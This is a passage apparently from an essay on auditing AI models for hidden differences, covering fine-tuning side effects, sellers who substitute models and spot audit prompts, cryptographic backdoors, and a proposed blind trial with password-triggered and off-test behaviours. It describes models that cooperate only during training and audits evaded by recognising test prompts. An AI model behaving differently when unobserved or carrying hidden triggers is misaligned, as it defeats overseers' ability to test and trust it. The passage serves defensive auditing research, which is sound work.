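Rare accidental differences are the most likely case, since fine-tuning and compression regularly produce unexpected side effects. Many of these appear on whole families of prompts, so combining random sampling with targeted searches has a fair chance of finding them.

A dishonest seller could also realistically recognise a test, since this takes only a filter that spots audit prompts. The audit by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggests that some sellers already substitute models. It is less clear how often models themselves change their behaviour because they recognise a test.

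A cryptographic backdoor exists only if the trainer deliberately plants it, so a company that distils its own model has little reason to expect one. Testing can't rule one out in weights downloaded from a stranger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest asking the trainer for a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker can backdoor some networks by tampering only with those numbers.

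Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly because an advanced AI system might learn to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is still in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled programs in their proof, though it could make a network hard to understand in a less formal sense. Their positive results may not apply to an AI that learned to cooperate only in training, because nothing guarantees that its triggers would be random. But its developer would have the training data and a record of training, which the defender in the game lacks.

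A blind trial could settle much of the disagreement about practical tests. One team would make many copies of a model and plant differences in some of them. Some differences would be side effects of fine-tuning, some would depend on a password, and some would appear only when a prompt didn't look like a test. In ordinary traffic, the differences would appear at rates ranging from one in 100 prompts to one in ten million. Other teams would audit the copies with a fixed budget, without knowing which ones had been changed.

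The trial should report how many differences the auditors found at each rate and how often they wrongly flagged an unchanged copy. If they regularly found accidental differences much rarer than 3/n, where n is the number of prompts they could run, then targeted search and forecasting would deserve considerable trust. If they did little better than random sampling, a clean audit should be treated as evidence only against differences more common than 3/n, the limit given by the rule of three. The auditors would be expected to miss the password triggers, and finding them would show only that those particular triggers were badly hidden.
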